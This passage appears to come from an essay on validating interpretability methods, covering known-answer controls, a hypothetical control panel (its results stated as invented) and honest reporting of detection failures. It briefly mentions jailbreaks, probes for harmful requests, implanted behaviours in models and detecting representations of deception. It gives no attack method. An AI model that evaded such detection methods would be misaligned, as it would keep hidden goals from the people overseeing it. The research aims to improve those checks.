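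The framework is more convincing as a list of questions than as a scoring system. Sanchez and Yu rate four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each tier, without numerical thresholds, and Yu helped develop all four. None is rated robust on tier 4. The highest-rated method, iterative random forests, is rated robust on tier 5 partly because laboratory experiments confirmed 4 of 5 suggested genetic effects on a heart disease. That result is impressive for such hard predictions, but it is compatible with a true rate as low as 34%.

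### The case for easy controls

An easy control can still save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate methods, of which 20 are sound. An easy control takes one day per method, and a full set of tests takes 20 days. Testing every method fully would take 2,000 days. If 95% of the sound methods and 30% of the others pass the easy control, only 43 methods need the full tests. The total falls to 960 days, but one sound method is wrongly rejected. This works only if the easy control is easy for every candidate. A method designed for curved structures might fail on a linear one and never reach the tests it would have passed.

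Known-answer tests therefore make sense at the start of an evaluation, before experts review the output, although in TRUST they don't appear until tier 4.

A narrow claim about a method also needs validation only on the cases it covers. A company that wants to detect one kind of harmful request in one model can test a probe on requests of that kind, without checking whether it works on chess. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this view in 2025, arguing that researchers should choose practical tasks where success would advance their ultimate goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks.

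Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative about the goal only if it rules out other explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. The company's requests will change, for instance when users invent new jailbreaks. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) also warns that assumptions which seem valid in controlled settings may silently fail in use. The reply is right about claims that go beyond the tested data, but it isn't an objection to claims limited to that data. Joshi and colleagues end their checklist by asking authors to state that limit, and give the example of a result that applies to English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, but not to other languages, larger models or different tasks.

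### A panel for one method

To support broader claims, researchers need a set of controls that differ in domain, difficulty and form of structure. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that the circuits returned by discovery methods behaved very differently across tasks, so a single task could have given a misleading ranking. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the same precaution for implanted behaviours, using several versions of each model trained in different ways.

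Suppose a laboratory has developed a method that searches activations without labels and returns a list of features, singly or in related groups. It runs each control 60 times, with new text samples and a new random start for each run. A run counts as a detection if the returned features match the known structure on fresh data. Before the first run, the laboratory sets the pass mark for each positive control at 48 detections out of 60, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity on that control is above 0.68. It allows no false alarms on the negative control. The results below are invented.

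| Role in the panel | Control | Detections in 60 runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | Chess model: an en passant capture is legal | 59 | Pass |
| Hard case | Chess model: the player to move can give check | 17 | Fail |
| Different geometry | Mistral 7B: seven weekdays in calendar order around a ring | 52 | Pass |
| Constructed structure, common | Synthetic vectors: features active in more than 1% of samples | 58 | Pass |
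| Constructed structure, rare | Synthetic vectors: features active in less than 0.1% of samples | 9 | Fail |
| Negative control | Untrained copies of the chess model: en passant | 0 | Pass |

The easy and hard cases use the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the gap in results. Linear probes can decode both variables from that model, so the method is responsible for the failure on the hard case.

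The laboratory should not average these results. The five positive controls give 195 detections in 300 runs, or 65%, but adding another easy control would raise that figure without improving the method. Sixty runs on one variable show how reliably the method finds that variable in that model, so they should not be counted as 60 tasks.

When a variable is hard to detect, a null result is much weaker evidence than a detection. With the false-positive rate at 5%, roughly the highest that 60 clean runs allow, a detection multiplies the odds that the structure is present by 0.28/0.05, or nearly 6, even for a variable as hard to detect as the chance to give check. A null result on such a variable divides the odds by only about 1.3. For a variable as easy as en passant, a null result divides them by at least 12, even at the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity.

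A paper might be tempted to report that "the method reliably finds the structures that neural networks represent". A fair summary would be longer:

In 59 of 60 runs on a chess model, the method found the variable for whether an en passant capture was legal. It found the variable for whether the player could give check in only 17 of 60, although linear probes can read both. It recovered the order of the weekdays in Mistral 7B in 52 of 60 runs. On synthetic data, it found common features in 58 of 60 runs and rare ones in 9 of 60. It produced no false positives in 60 untrained chess models. A detection is therefore evidence that a trained model represents the structure, but the method often misses rare or faint variables, so failing to detect one is not evidence that it is absent. We have not tested the method on continuous curves or on models larger than Mistral 7B.

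The abstract should also include the failures, since many readers read only the abstract. If the laboratory later applies the method to a new variable and finds nothing, the paper should name the control the variable most resembles. "We did not detect a representation of deception, and the method also misses most rare features in synthetic data" is much more informative than "the model does not represent deception".

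The panel also suggests that the method may miss chances to give check because they are too rare in the sample, as with the rare synthetic features. The laboratory can test this by choosing positions so that these chances are as frequent as a common synthetic feature, then running the method another 60 times. If it still fails, rarity is not the main problem, and the laboratory should look at how the model encodes the variable.
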